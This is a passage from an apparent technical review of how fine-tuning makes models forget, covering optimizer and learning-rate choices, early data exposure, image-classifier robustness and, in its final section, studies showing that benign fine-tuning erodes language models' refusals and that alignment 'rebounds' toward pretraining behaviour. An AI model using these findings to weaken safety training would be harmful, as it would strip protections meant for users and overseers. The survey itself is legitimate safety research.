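| Share of training spent lowering the rate | 20% | 5% |

The peak learning rate that gave the best frontier was ten times the one that gave the best base model. It was the highest rate tested, and 5% was the shortest decay tested, so the best settings for retention could be even more extreme. Developers usually tune these settings by pretraining loss alone, and those who do will pick a model that forgets more than necessary.

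Watts and colleagues share several members with the team that discovered catastrophic overtraining, so results from other groups are especially useful. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares models pretrained with and without learning rate decay, at 1 and 8 billion parameters. Models pretrained with decay could score higher as base models, but those without it consistently did better after fine-tuning. The models without decay were also in flatter regions of the loss. This is some evidence that decay increases sharpness, which a short test by Rofin and colleagues had left unresolved. However, the study measured performance after fine-tuning, which depends on learning as well as forgetting.

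### Sharpness-aware training of a released model

Because the learning-rate decay seemed important, Watts and colleagues tried using SAM only at the end of training, where it adds little to the total compute. They started with OLMo-2-1B, an open model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained two copies on another 50 billion tokens while the learning rate fell, one with AdamW and the other with SAM. The AdamW copy averaged 43.2 on ten benchmarks and the SAM copy 42.9, so they were nearly matched on a second kind of capability proxy.

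Watts and colleagues fine-tuned both copies and compared the drop in benchmark average at the same loss on the new task. The SAM copy's average fell 31% less after training on MetaMath, 22% less after another mathematics dataset and 35% less after Tülu 3. They report no reduction in forgetting with MusicPile, although it had shown some of the largest benefits in the small models. They don't know which properties of a dataset determine whether lower sharpness helps.

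The SAM copy also lost 40% less after 4-bit quantization, but most of that difference comes from one benchmark.

| | AdamW, before → after | SAM, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | 43.2 → 38.9 | 42.9 → 40.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.0 → 21.6 | 42.5 → 35.2 |
| Average of the other nine | 43.1 → 40.8 | 43.0 → 41.2 |

Watts and colleagues measured both losses from AdamW's starting score of 43.2, which slightly favours AdamW. Excluding GSM8K and measuring each copy from its own starting score gives drops of 2.3 points for AdamW and 1.8 for SAM. SAM's drop is still smaller, but by about a fifth rather than two fifths. The appendix lists only one random seed for this stage of training, so it is hard to know how much the results would vary between runs.

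*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller benefits. The group continued pretraining two small released models, with and without sharpness-aware methods, and then quantized them to 4 bits. Quantization raised Pythia-70M's perplexity by 11.1% after ordinary AdamW training and by 10.4% to 10.5% after the sharpness-aware versions. It raised the perplexity of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by about 3.6% either way.

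The two findings may be compatible, because Geetika and colleagues trained for only about 400 million tokens. Watts and colleagues used more than a hundred times as many for the billion-parameter model, and in their small models SAM's advantage grew with longer training. But the weaker result suggests that a brief period of sharpness-aware training won't reliably make an existing model robust.

### Early exposure to the target data

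A developer may care less about general ability than about a behaviour the model learned in post-training, such as following instructions. The obvious predictor of whether that behaviour will last is the model's score on it when post-training ends. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this score predicts how much of the behaviour survives when somebody else fine-tunes the model.

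Feng and colleagues pretrained models on general web text, post-trained them on a smaller target dataset, and then fine-tuned them on something unrelated. They used four sequences of target and later data: music then chemistry, music then instructions, instructions then chemistry, and instructions then music. Most of the models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. The researchers repeated some experiments with billion-parameter models pretrained on 20 billion tokens.

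The immediate loss is the loss on the target data when post-training ends, and the retained loss is the loss on the same data after the later fine-tuning. The drop in performance is the retained loss minus the immediate loss, so the retained loss alone doesn't measure it.

They varied early exposure, meaning how much of the target dataset they mixed into pretraining. The mixing fraction λ runs from 0 (none of the dataset) to 1 (one complete pass). Even a complete pass over their largest target dataset, 300 million tokens, made up only about 3% of pretraining.

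In one set of experiments, every model was post-trained on music until its validation loss stopped improving, then fine-tuned on chemistry. Right after post-training, the loss on music was nearly the same at every mixing fraction. After the chemistry training, however, the models with more early exposure to music had a lower loss on it. Models with nearly equal scores had again retained different amounts, this time when the score directly measured the behaviour at risk.

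Models with early exposure had also seen the music data more often before post-training, and that alone could have helped. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the experiment in which every model saw each target example exactly once. For instance, with 300 million tokens and a mixing fraction of 0.25, a model saw 75 million during pretraining and the other 225 million in post-training.

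Under this fixed budget, more early exposure made the immediate loss worse, because less data remained for post-training, but it improved the retained loss. Models that started with a worse score on music finished with a better one, so they must also have lost less. A developer who chose by the immediate score would have put all the target data in post-training, but Feng and colleagues conclude that the best division for retention puts some of it in pretraining and some in post-training.

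The first two comparisons used only one learning rate for the later fine-tuning, so the problem with single checkpoints could affect them. Feng and colleagues also varied the settings of both post-training and fine-tuning and plotted the frontiers between retained loss and loss on the new task. Early exposure improved the frontier in all four sequences at 135 million parameters.

The results at a billion parameters were mostly similar. When the target was FLAN, an older set of instructions, early exposure made no noticeable difference to this frontier, though it helped models keep more of their general ability. When the target was Tülu 3, early exposure improved the frontier again.

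Feng and colleagues looked for the same pattern in OLMo-2-7B, a released model whose pretraining they could not change. They fine-tuned its instruction-tuned version on chemistry and measured the change in loss on 50,000 examples from its instruction training. Loss rose less on familiar examples, meaning those on which the base model already had a low loss. Among examples that the instruction-tuned model performed equally well on, familiar ones were still forgotten about four times less than unfamiliar ones. Familiarity is an imperfect proxy for early exposure, because a base model can also have a low loss on text that is simply predictable, and such text may be easier to retain for other reasons.

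### Why early exposure might help

Feng and colleagues explain their results with a two-layer linear network, like the one Springer and colleagues used. In this model, each task depends on a set of features. Some are the same for every task. Others are shared between tasks that need different values for them, so learning one task disturbs another. Specialized features, the third group, matter only for the target data.

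During pretraining, the network learns strong features first. Without any target data, the specialized features have no strength and stay at zero. If a share α of the training data comes from the target and a specialized feature has strength β in the target data, its strength in the mixture is αβ. A small share of target data can therefore be enough to teach the network a feature that is strong in that data.

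A feature at exactly zero can't grow later, because in this network each update to a feature is multiplied by the feature's current value. Without early exposure, post-training must therefore change the shared features, and fine-tuning on another task changes them back. With early exposure, post-training can use the specialized features. Later fine-tuning on data that don't involve those features doesn't change them, because it produces no gradient for them.

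The mechanism is plausible, but the formal proof relies on two assumptions that can't both be true. Feng and colleagues first assume that β, the strength of specialized features in the target data, is less than half the amount by which post-training has to shift a shared feature. This means that shared features have a strength of more than 2β in the target data. The second assumption is that specialized features are stronger than shared ones in the mixture. But if target data make up a share α of the mixture, they alone give shared features a strength of more than 2αβ, compared with αβ for specialized ones. The theory is therefore better treated as an illustration of how early exposure might work than as a proof.

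Two changes to post-training also improved retention. Replay mixes a little general text, here 1%, into the post-training data. Dropout randomly switches off a small share of the model's internal units at each step, which discourages the model from relying on a few of them. At 135 million parameters, both improved the frontier further when combined with early exposure. At a billion parameters, dropout still helped models retain the target behaviour but often reduced their general ability somewhat. Replay made little difference to the target behaviour but helped preserve general ability. Combining early exposure, replay and dropout gave the best frontier for the target behaviour.

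### Can scores still predict retention?

These experiments refute the idea that a score is sufficient to determine retention, but a score can be insufficient and still be a useful predictor. People of the same height differ in weight, yet taller people weigh more on average. A simple equation separates the two questions:

retention = a + b × score + c × recipe

Here "recipe" means everything about training that the score doesn't capture, such as sharpness or early exposure. Comparing models with equal scores removes the second term and shows that *c* isn't zero. It gives no information about *b*, which is how much retention changes with the score when the recipe stays the same.

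In practice, the correlation between scores and retention also depends on how much developers' training recipes vary. Watts and colleagues describe AdamW with gradual learning-rate decay, tuned for the lowest pretraining loss, as the standard recipe behind OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Llama 3. If most models come from similar recipes, differences in retention that scores don't show may be modest, and scores may predict retention fairly well. If recipes vary a lot, and the ones that raise scores also make models fragile, the correlation could disappear or become negative.

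The choice of optimizer is a realistic source of such variation. Some developers now pretrain large models with Muon, a newer optimizer that usually reaches a given loss with less compute than AdamW. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai et al., 2026) compares the two in models with 30 to 600 million parameters, using nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. When each optimizer was tuned for the lowest pretraining loss, Muon's base models always had lower loss than AdamW's. They also had the better learning–forgetting frontier when pretraining was short. With enough pretraining data, however, AdamW's models had the better frontier despite their higher pretraining loss.

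This reversal came earlier in larger models. On a mathematics dataset, AdamW took the lead at 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest models and at 10 in the largest. Ten is below the roughly 20 that makes the best use of compute, and current models usually train on far more. If the trend continued, the optimizer with the better score would produce the less robust model at every realistic budget. But the largest model here had 600 million parameters, so the trend would have to hold over a very large increase in size.

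Li and colleagues suggest a measure that might do better than pretraining loss. Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Their margin-to-spread ratio is

(correct token's logit − average of the other logits) / standard deviation of the other logits

If the correct token has a logit of 12 and the others average 2 with a standard deviation of 2.5, the ratio is 4. A higher ratio means the correct token is further ahead of the others, so changes to the logits are less likely to displace it. Muon models had the higher ratio after short pretraining and AdamW models after long pretraining, which matches the direction of the reversal in fine-tuning. The two reversals did not always happen at the same amount of data, because the frontier also depends on how good the base model was.

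To estimate the correlation, researchers would need to fine-tune many released models under a wide range of settings and plot retention against the models' original scores. Watts, Feng, Li and their colleagues instead chose recipes to produce differences, so their experiments are useful for finding causes, but their models are a poor sample of the ones people use.

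## Loss of robustness in fine-tuned image models

Researchers have made plots that compare hundreds of image classifiers, with one point per model, but such plots are missing for language models. Most of them show how well the classifiers handle a change in the images, and the more accurate models nearly always do better. When researchers fine-tune the models first, the more accurate ones can do worse.

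### Accuracy on familiar and shifted images

The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. In 2019, researchers built a second test set, ImageNet-V2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored noticeably lower on the new photographs, but those that scored higher on the original set also tended to score higher on the new one.

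Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how far this pattern extends, using more than 3,000 trained models. As a proxy for capability, they used accuracy on familiar data, meaning new images from the same source as the training set, and compared it with accuracy on shifted data, such as satellite photographs from later years or camera-trap photographs of animals in new places. Across 219 ImageNet models, a straight-line fit on accuracy on familiar data explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, after both scores were rescaled to spread out values near 0% and 100%. On other datasets, old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. Training a model for longer or on more of the same data only moved it along the line.

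The linear trend did not always hold. In one task, models had to spot tumours in tissue slides from a hospital they had not seen in training. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one. The trend also failed to hold for some artificial changes, such as adding random noise to small images.

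Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give the equation of the line for ImageNet-V2:

logit(ImageNet-V2 accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The table shows what it predicts for three models.

| ImageNet accuracy | Predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy (level) | Drop | Proportion retained | Drop in logits |
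|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57.2% | 12.8 points | 82% | 0.56 |
| 80% | 68.8% | 11.2 points | 86% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 82.3% | 7.7 points | 91% | 0.66 |

More accurate models look more robust because they score higher on the new photographs and lose both fewer points and a smaller proportion of their original accuracy. On the logit scale, though, they lose slightly more, so their smaller drop in points comes from accuracy being capped at 100%. The fitted line does show that a model that scores higher on familiar photographs will almost certainly score higher on the new ones too.

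### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Because the line is so regular, researchers can ask whether a model does better on shifted data than its familiar accuracy predicts. The difference is called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted by the line

A model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet and 72% on ImageNet-V2 has an effective robustness of 3.2 points. In an earlier survey of 204 ImageNet models, only a handful had any effective robustness, and most of the high-accuracy models among them had been pretrained on much larger and more varied datasets than ImageNet.

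Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and tested them after every pass through the data. Effective robustness rose at first and then declined. By the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, the models had lost their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on two harder test sets, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Models trained from scratch never had significant effective robustness.

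Larger models and models with more pretraining data reached higher peaks in robustness, but on ImageNet-V2 they lost all of that advantage.

Accuracy on both familiar and shifted images kept rising during fine-tuning, even as effective robustness fell. Suppose a model scores 70% on ImageNet and 61% on ImageNet-V2 halfway through fine-tuning, then finishes with 80% and 68.8%. Its accuracy on the shifted images has risen by 7.8 points, but its effective robustness has fallen from 3.8 points to zero.

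Andreassen and colleagues suspected that the models were forgetting what they had learned in pretraining, so they replayed some of the pretraining data. Without replay, a small network pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on that dataset by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With replay, it kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet but retained no more effective robustness than without it. This suggests that remembering the old task and coping with unfamiliar images are at least partly separate abilities.

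### The ImageNet-RIB benchmark

Fine-tuning on ImageNet is a mild perturbation because ImageNet is large and varied. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on much smaller, more unusual datasets and found that the models that were best before fine-tuning could be the worst afterward.

The study used eight variants of ImageNet. Five contain new pictures: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because models get them wrong), ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions), ImageNet-Sketch, and ObjectNet (objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds). The other three are copies of ImageNet's validation photographs that were turned into cartoons, turned into drawings, or corrupted with blur and noise (ImageNet-C).

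The researchers fine-tuned each model on one variant, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for all eight. The robustness improvement for variant *i* is the average change in accuracy on the others:

RI = (1/7) × sum over the other seven variants of (accuracy after − accuracy before)

A model's overall score is the mean over all eight variants. This score is the drop with its sign reversed, so the level has to be calculated separately.

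The main comparison used five vision transformers of the same size and design (ViT-B/16). Two had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million labelled images, and one on ordinary ImageNet. The other two had been pretrained with CLIP, a method that teaches a model to match images to their captions. One of these used 400 million captioned images gathered by OpenAI, and the other used LAION-2B, a public dataset of two billion. All five had then been trained on ordinary ImageNet, so they started with the same task and categories. In the table, "AugReg" marks a training recipe that uses altered copies of the images and other safeguards against overfitting.

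| Pretraining data | ImageNet accuracy before | Average on the variants before | Average after (level) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet + AugReg | 79.2% | 42.7% | 44.0% | +1.3 points |
| ImageNet-21K | 81.8% | 50.1% | 50.0% | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-21K + AugReg | 84.5% | 57.8% | 52.3% | −5.5 |
| OpenAI | 85.3% | 60.6% | 22.6% | −38.0 |
| LAION-2B | 85.5% | 61.5% | 23.4% | −38.1 |

(The averages are calculated from the published results. For ObjectNet they use the starting scores implied by the reported changes, because the paper's table of starting scores gives lower figures for four of the models.)

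Models with higher ImageNet accuracy lost more, in exactly the order of their starting scores. The LAION-2B model started almost 19 points ahead of the weakest model and finished more than 20 points behind it. It kept only 38% of its original average, and correcting for chance would barely change this figure because guessing would score well under 1%. The reversal is much larger than in catastrophic overtraining, where longer pretraining lowered OLMo-1B's score by a few points.

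But ImageNet accuracy explains the losses poorly. The third and fourth models in the table are less than a point apart on ImageNet, yet one lost 5.5 points and the other lost 38. The two caption-trained models must differ from the rest in something other than accuracy.

The small gain for the weakest model is also doubtful because the variants overlap. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-C, this model gained 26 points on the cartoons and 31 on the drawings, which are copies of the photographs it had just been trained on. Its scores fell on all five sets of new pictures, by about three points on average, but its overall score for this round was still +5.9, the highest of the eight rounds. Without that round, its overall gain would be about 0.6 points instead of 1.3. Overlap can't explain the collapse of the strongest models, because it raises scores.

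### Possible causes of the collapse

Hwang and colleagues found that the strongest models didn't lose robustness by learning the new datasets too fast and overfitting. The OpenAI model learned the slowest of the five, and both caption-trained models were already losing robustness early in fine-tuning. Using held-out examples of the new dataset to choose when to stop didn't help either, and the LAION-2B model still lost 40.4 points.

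Ordinary photographs had a similar effect, so the strange style of sketches and cartoons doesn't explain the loss. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's validation photographs lowered the LAION-2B model's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 75.6% to 59.4%, while the model pretrained only on ImageNet stayed at about 67%. All the models had already trained on ImageNet's much larger training set, so the validation photographs were not a new kind of data for them.

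The amount of fine-tuning data seems to matter. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B model that had never been trained on ImageNet, using between a few and several hundred photographs per category. With few photographs, accuracy collapsed on both ImageNet and the variants, and it recovered as the number grew. The supervised models, which learned from category labels, instead became gradually less accurate on shifted images as the fine-tuning set grew.

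The size of the pretraining dataset and the use of the CLIP method varied together in the main comparison, so it is harder to tell which is the cause. Hwang and colleagues therefore tested CLIP versions of an older network, ResNet-50, trained on different numbers of captioned images.

| Pretraining data for ResNet-50 CLIP | Average before | Average after (level) | Proportion retained |
|---|---|---|---|
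| YFCC, 15 million images | 15.3% | 12.7% | 83% |
| CC, 12 million images | 21.4% | 14.3% | 67% |
| OpenAI, 400 million images | 36.8% | 12.7% | 35% |

They conclude that the CLIP method alone doesn't cause severe degradation. This seems right, but the weaker models also had much less robustness to lose, and all three models scored within two points of each other after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removed the benefit of the extra data but didn't make the initially best model clearly worse than the others.

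Two vision transformers allow a closer comparison because both learned from LAION captions by the same method. The one trained on 400 million images fell 31.2 points, from 50.2% to 19.0%, and the one trained on two billion fell 37.4 points, from 53.5% to 16.1%. More data again went with a larger drop and a lower final level, but the drop was already large at 400 million images, and the final levels differed by only 2.9 points.

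Hwang and colleagues didn't test any supervised model pretrained on more than 100 million images. Andreassen and colleagues tested such models, pretrained on a Google collection called JFT, and these returned to the line without collapsing. But they fine-tuned the models on all of ImageNet, so the larger fine-tuning set could be why the models didn't collapse.

### The choice of fine-tuning method

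Hwang and colleagues also compared fine-tuning methods that limit how much a model changes. The table shows the average change in accuracy on the variants for three of the vision transformers.

| Method | ImageNet + AugReg | ImageNet-21K + AugReg | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
| Linear probing (trains only the last layer) | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
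| LoRA (trains a small set of added weights) | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 |
| EWC (penalizes changes to weights that mattered before) | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.5 |
| LwF (penalizes changes to the model's earlier outputs) | +3.1 | −1.0 | −33.9 |
| WiSE-FT (averages the weights from before and after) | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 |
| Model soup (averages the original and three fine-tuned versions) | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 |

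With linear probing, the LAION-2B model finishes at 59.5%, about level with the best result for ImageNet-21K (60.0%, from the model soup) and far above anything the ImageNet model achieved. Whether the strongest starting model is a bad choice therefore depends on the fine-tuning method. But linear probing usually learns the new dataset less well, so a fair comparison would need learning–forgetting frontiers like those researchers have drawn for language models.

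These results depend heavily on settings, such as the mixing ratio in WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The standard version uses equal shares. When the researchers raised the share of the original weights to 90%, the LAION-2B model's loss of robustness shrank from 21.6 points to 2.4, although they chose this ratio by looking at the test results.

The learning rate is another plausible cause. In the main experiments, ordinary fine-tuning used stochastic gradient descent with momentum for every model, with the same learning rate, which started at 0.005 and gradually fell. If the caption-trained models have a sharper loss, a rate that suits the others could be far too high for them. LoRA left the three vision transformers with no previous ImageNet training at about 1% accuracy, which looks more like failed training than forgetting.

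Hwang and colleagues found that the collapse on small subsets of ImageNet persisted when they varied the learning rate and the number of passes. They ran this check on only one LAION-2B model, so unsuitable settings could still explain part of the losses in the main experiments. Linear probing avoided almost all of the damage, so the finding is better read as a warning about retraining all the weights of such models on small datasets than as a general law about large pretraining datasets.

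### Distance between datasets as a predictor

Perhaps the new data predict the damage, even if accuracy before fine-tuning doesn't. Hwang and colleagues used a method called optimal transport to measure how far each variant is from ordinary ImageNet. It pairs up the items in two datasets so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible, and uses that average as the distance between the datasets. Suppose one dataset has items at positions 1 and 4 on a line, and the other at 2 and 7. Pairing 1 with 2 and 4 with 7 gives distances of 1 and 3, an average of 2. The other pairing gives distances of 6 and 2, an average of 4, so the distance between the datasets is 2. For images, the positions are a model's internal representations, and the method also accounts for the category labels.

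Models tended to lose more ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning on more distant variants. With ordinary fine-tuning, the correlation between distance and remaining ImageNet accuracy ranged from −0.64 to −0.77 across the four models reported.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers left out the three variants made from validation photographs, so each correlation uses only five datasets and would have to reach about −0.88 to be statistically significant. For the model pretrained on ImageNet with AugReg, the result depends almost entirely on ImageNet-V2, the closest variant, because fine-tuning on it did the least damage. Among the other four variants, the correlation is about zero. ObjectNet is the most distant of them, but fine-tuning on it lowered this model's ImageNet score by 4.8 points, compared with 9.4 for ImageNet-R.

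Distance tracks accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, but Hwang and colleagues found no consistent link between distance and accuracy on the shifted variants used to test robustness. Distance also can't explain why the caption-trained models collapsed after fine-tuning on ImageNet's own validation photographs, which are about as close to the ImageNet training data as new images can be.

### Larger models that forget less

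Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. They trained image models on one task after another, for example on five categories of CIFAR-10 and then the other five, and measured how much accuracy the models lost on the earlier task. Pretrained models forgot much less than models trained from scratch, and forgetting decreased further with larger models and more pretraining data.

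Model size probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Hwang and colleagues tested three sizes of vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K with AugReg. After ordinary fine-tuning, the small model lost 2.3 points, the medium one 5.5 and the large one 2.1, which shows no clear trend with size. All three lost far less than the caption-trained models, which were no larger than the medium one.

The two groups also measured different things. Ramasesh and colleagues tested the models on a task they had recently been trained to do, while most of Hwang and colleagues' tests used pictures of a kind the models had never trained on. Andreassen and colleagues' replay experiment shows that a model can still do a task it was recently trained on after losing its ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of pictures. But this difference in tests can't be the whole explanation, because the LAION-2B model that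 Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned on a few photographs per category also did badly on ordinary ImageNet.

The size of the fine-tuning dataset is a more promising explanation for the collapse. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per category, while ImageNet-V2 has only ten. The LAION-2B model recovered when it had more photographs to learn from, so a sequence of tasks with larger datasets might not have caused the collapse.

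Pretraining data may matter even more. Ramasesh and colleagues pretrained their image models mainly on ImageNet-21K with labels. In ImageNet-RIB, models pretrained this way lost between 0.1 and 5.5 points with ordinary fine-tuning, and still finished ahead of the model pretrained on ImageNet alone. The two studies conflict very little where their pretraining data overlap. The severe losses appear only in models trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, and Ramasesh and colleagues did not include such models in their main experiments on successive tasks.

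## Safety behaviour after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a language model's behaviour even when its benchmark scores stay the same or rise. The best-studied example is a model that stops refusing dangerous requests.

Fine-tuning is likely to erode refusals more easily than knowledge. Grammar, arithmetic and common facts appear throughout pretraining data, and almost any later task uses them. A model learns to refuse mostly in post-training, from far less data, and few fine-tuning datasets contain requests it should refuse. A model that refuses to explain something usually still has the information, so a small change may be enough to make it answer.

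In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers, and both models gave more harmful responses afterwards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work and later studies that found the same effect after training on school mathematics.

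Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the damage comes from the new content or from fine-tuning itself. They had Llama 3.2 1B answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than the one trained on the datasets' original answers. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the difference between the new data and what the model would have written.

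### The wrapper account

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) offered an early explanation in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They argued that fine-tuning usually adds a thin layer of processing, which they call a wrapper, that changes what the model does with an ability, and that it rarely removes the ability itself.

Researchers in one study worked mainly with small artificial models whose abilities they could specify exactly. In one experiment, they built a model that counted one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. The two counts always differed by a fixed amount in the fine-tuning strings. If there are always two more b's than a's, for example, the model can keep counting a's and add two. It would then wrongly report five b's in a string with three a's and nine b's.

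Removing a few weights or internal units often restored the original behaviour. A few steps of training on the original kind of data also restored it. Jain and colleagues found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories.

If refusals are also wrappers, unrelated fine-tuning could remove them without changing the model's underlying knowledge. This explanation fits the 2023 findings well, but it comes from toy models, which are weak evidence about large ones. It also gives no reason to expect wrappers to be harder or easier to remove in more capable models.

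### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more general theory that does bear on capability. It defines elasticity as the tendency of a post-trained model to return to its pretrained behaviour under further training. Elasticity consists of resistance, which is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, which is a post-trained model's tendency to return faster the further post-training has moved it.

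The argument starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. An efficient code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a token to which the model gave probability *p*, which is the model's loss on that token measured in bits. A model with a lower loss on a dataset can therefore compress it into a smaller file.

Ji and colleagues then consider a model of limited size that has to compress three datasets together: a very large one (pretraining), a much smaller one (alignment, meaning training in the desired conduct) and a smaller one still (later fine-tuning). As the third dataset grows, the model compresses the first two less well. Up to a constant factor,

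change for alignment data / change for pretraining data ≈ size of pretraining data / size of alignment data

If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, fine-tuning worsens compression of the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the larger dataset to a stiff spring and the smaller one to a weak spring joined to it end to end. Pulling on the pair mostly stretches the weak spring.

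The theorem does not closely model real fine-tuning. It treats the model as learning all three datasets together, but in practice fine-tuning comes last and usually doesn't include the earlier data. It also assumes that probabilities within each dataset follow a particular heavy-tailed pattern, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call the main limitation of their theory.

One study tested resistance to fine-tuning by saving three checkpoints during one round of fine-tuning and collecting each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. It then trained earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' answers, and later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' answers. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. However, the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case), and the earlier answers may simply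 have been easier to predict.

In a test of rebound, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers. They were then trained on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. Models that had seen more examples of the desired behaviour started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of models that had seen fewer. The decline slowed after the early drop.

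The reversal in the final level is harder to dismiss than a larger drop, but the theory doesn't clearly predict it. A return to pretraining behaviour would explain why the models end up close together, but not why the one with the most safety training finishes lowest. The spring formula seems to predict the opposite, because more alignment data should make the weak spring stiffer.

### Model size and pretraining volume

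Ji and colleagues repeated the rebound experiment with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same pattern as pretraining increased, across checkpoints taken at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Ji and colleagues conclude that elasticity increases with both model size and the amount of pretraining data.

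For trained behaviour, this is the reverse of what cognitive reserve would predict, at least if robustness means a slow initial drop. Another possible explanation is that larger models learn faster from any data, including bad examples, without any pull towards pretraining. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining made small models more sensitive to fine-tuning in general, which could account for the TinyLlama result. A better test would be to fine-tune the models on neutral data and check whether their answers drift towards those of the base model. Ji and colleagues leave a quantitative analysis of elasticity and model size to future work.

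An elastic model keeps what it learned in pretraining and loses what it learned afterwards, so it retains general knowledge well and refusals poorly. Whether it counts as robust therefore depends on where the behaviour came from. Elasticity would be useful if the model had learned good behaviour in pretraining, but it would make bad behaviour learned then harder for a developer to train away. The early-exposure experiments by Feng and colleagues are consistent with this, since mixing the target data into pretraining made the target behaviour last longer.

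### Rising task performance and falling safety

In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked capability and safety in the same models. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for up to 20 epochs (full passes through the data). Two of their datasets, school mathematics problems and database queries, were harmless. They then sent the models malicious requests and had an automatic classifier judge the replies. The table converts the paper's failure rates into the share of requests that each model handled safely.

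| Model and fine-tuning data | Before | After 5 epochs | After 20 epochs (level) | Drop | Proportion retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 98.5% | 92.4% | 85.5% | 13.0 points | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 87.9% | 85.5% | 68.4% | 19.5 points | 78% |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 76.4% | 70.6% | 58.0% | 18.4 points | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 98.5% | 71.5% | 55.0% | 43.5 points | 56% |
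| Qwen 2.5 7B, code | 87.9% | 73.0% | 47.2% | 40.7 points | 54% |
| Mistral 7B, code | 76.4% | 65.5% | 37.6% | 38.8 points | 49% |

Zhang and colleagues report that performance on the new task generally kept improving as safety fell. A developer who chose a checkpoint by task score alone would therefore pick one of the least safe.

The model that was safest before fine-tuning kept the largest proportion of its safe behaviour on both datasets, although it also lost the most points on code. The choice of dataset made a bigger difference than the choice of model. This may be partly because the code dataset has several times as many examples as the mathematics one, so each epoch involves more training.

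Zhang and colleagues explain the decline by comparing the gradients of the task loss and the safety loss. For a small training step with learning rate η,

change in safety loss ≈ −η × (task gradient · safety gradient)

If the task and safety gradients point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and a step that improves the task makes safety worse. For example, if the task gradient is (3, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 2), their dot product is −2 and the step raises the safety loss by 2η. Removing the conflicting part leaves a task gradient of (3, 0). For a small step, this makes nine tenths of the original progress on the task and leaves safety unchanged.

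Zhang and colleagues found that, in the models they studied, the safety gradients lay in a small number of directions and often conflicted with the task gradients. They built a fine-tuning method that removes the conflicting part at each step, and report that it preserved nearly all of the original safety without hurting task performance. If other groups confirm this, learning the task does not require the loss of safety that ordinary fine-tuning causes.

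### Noise inside the model

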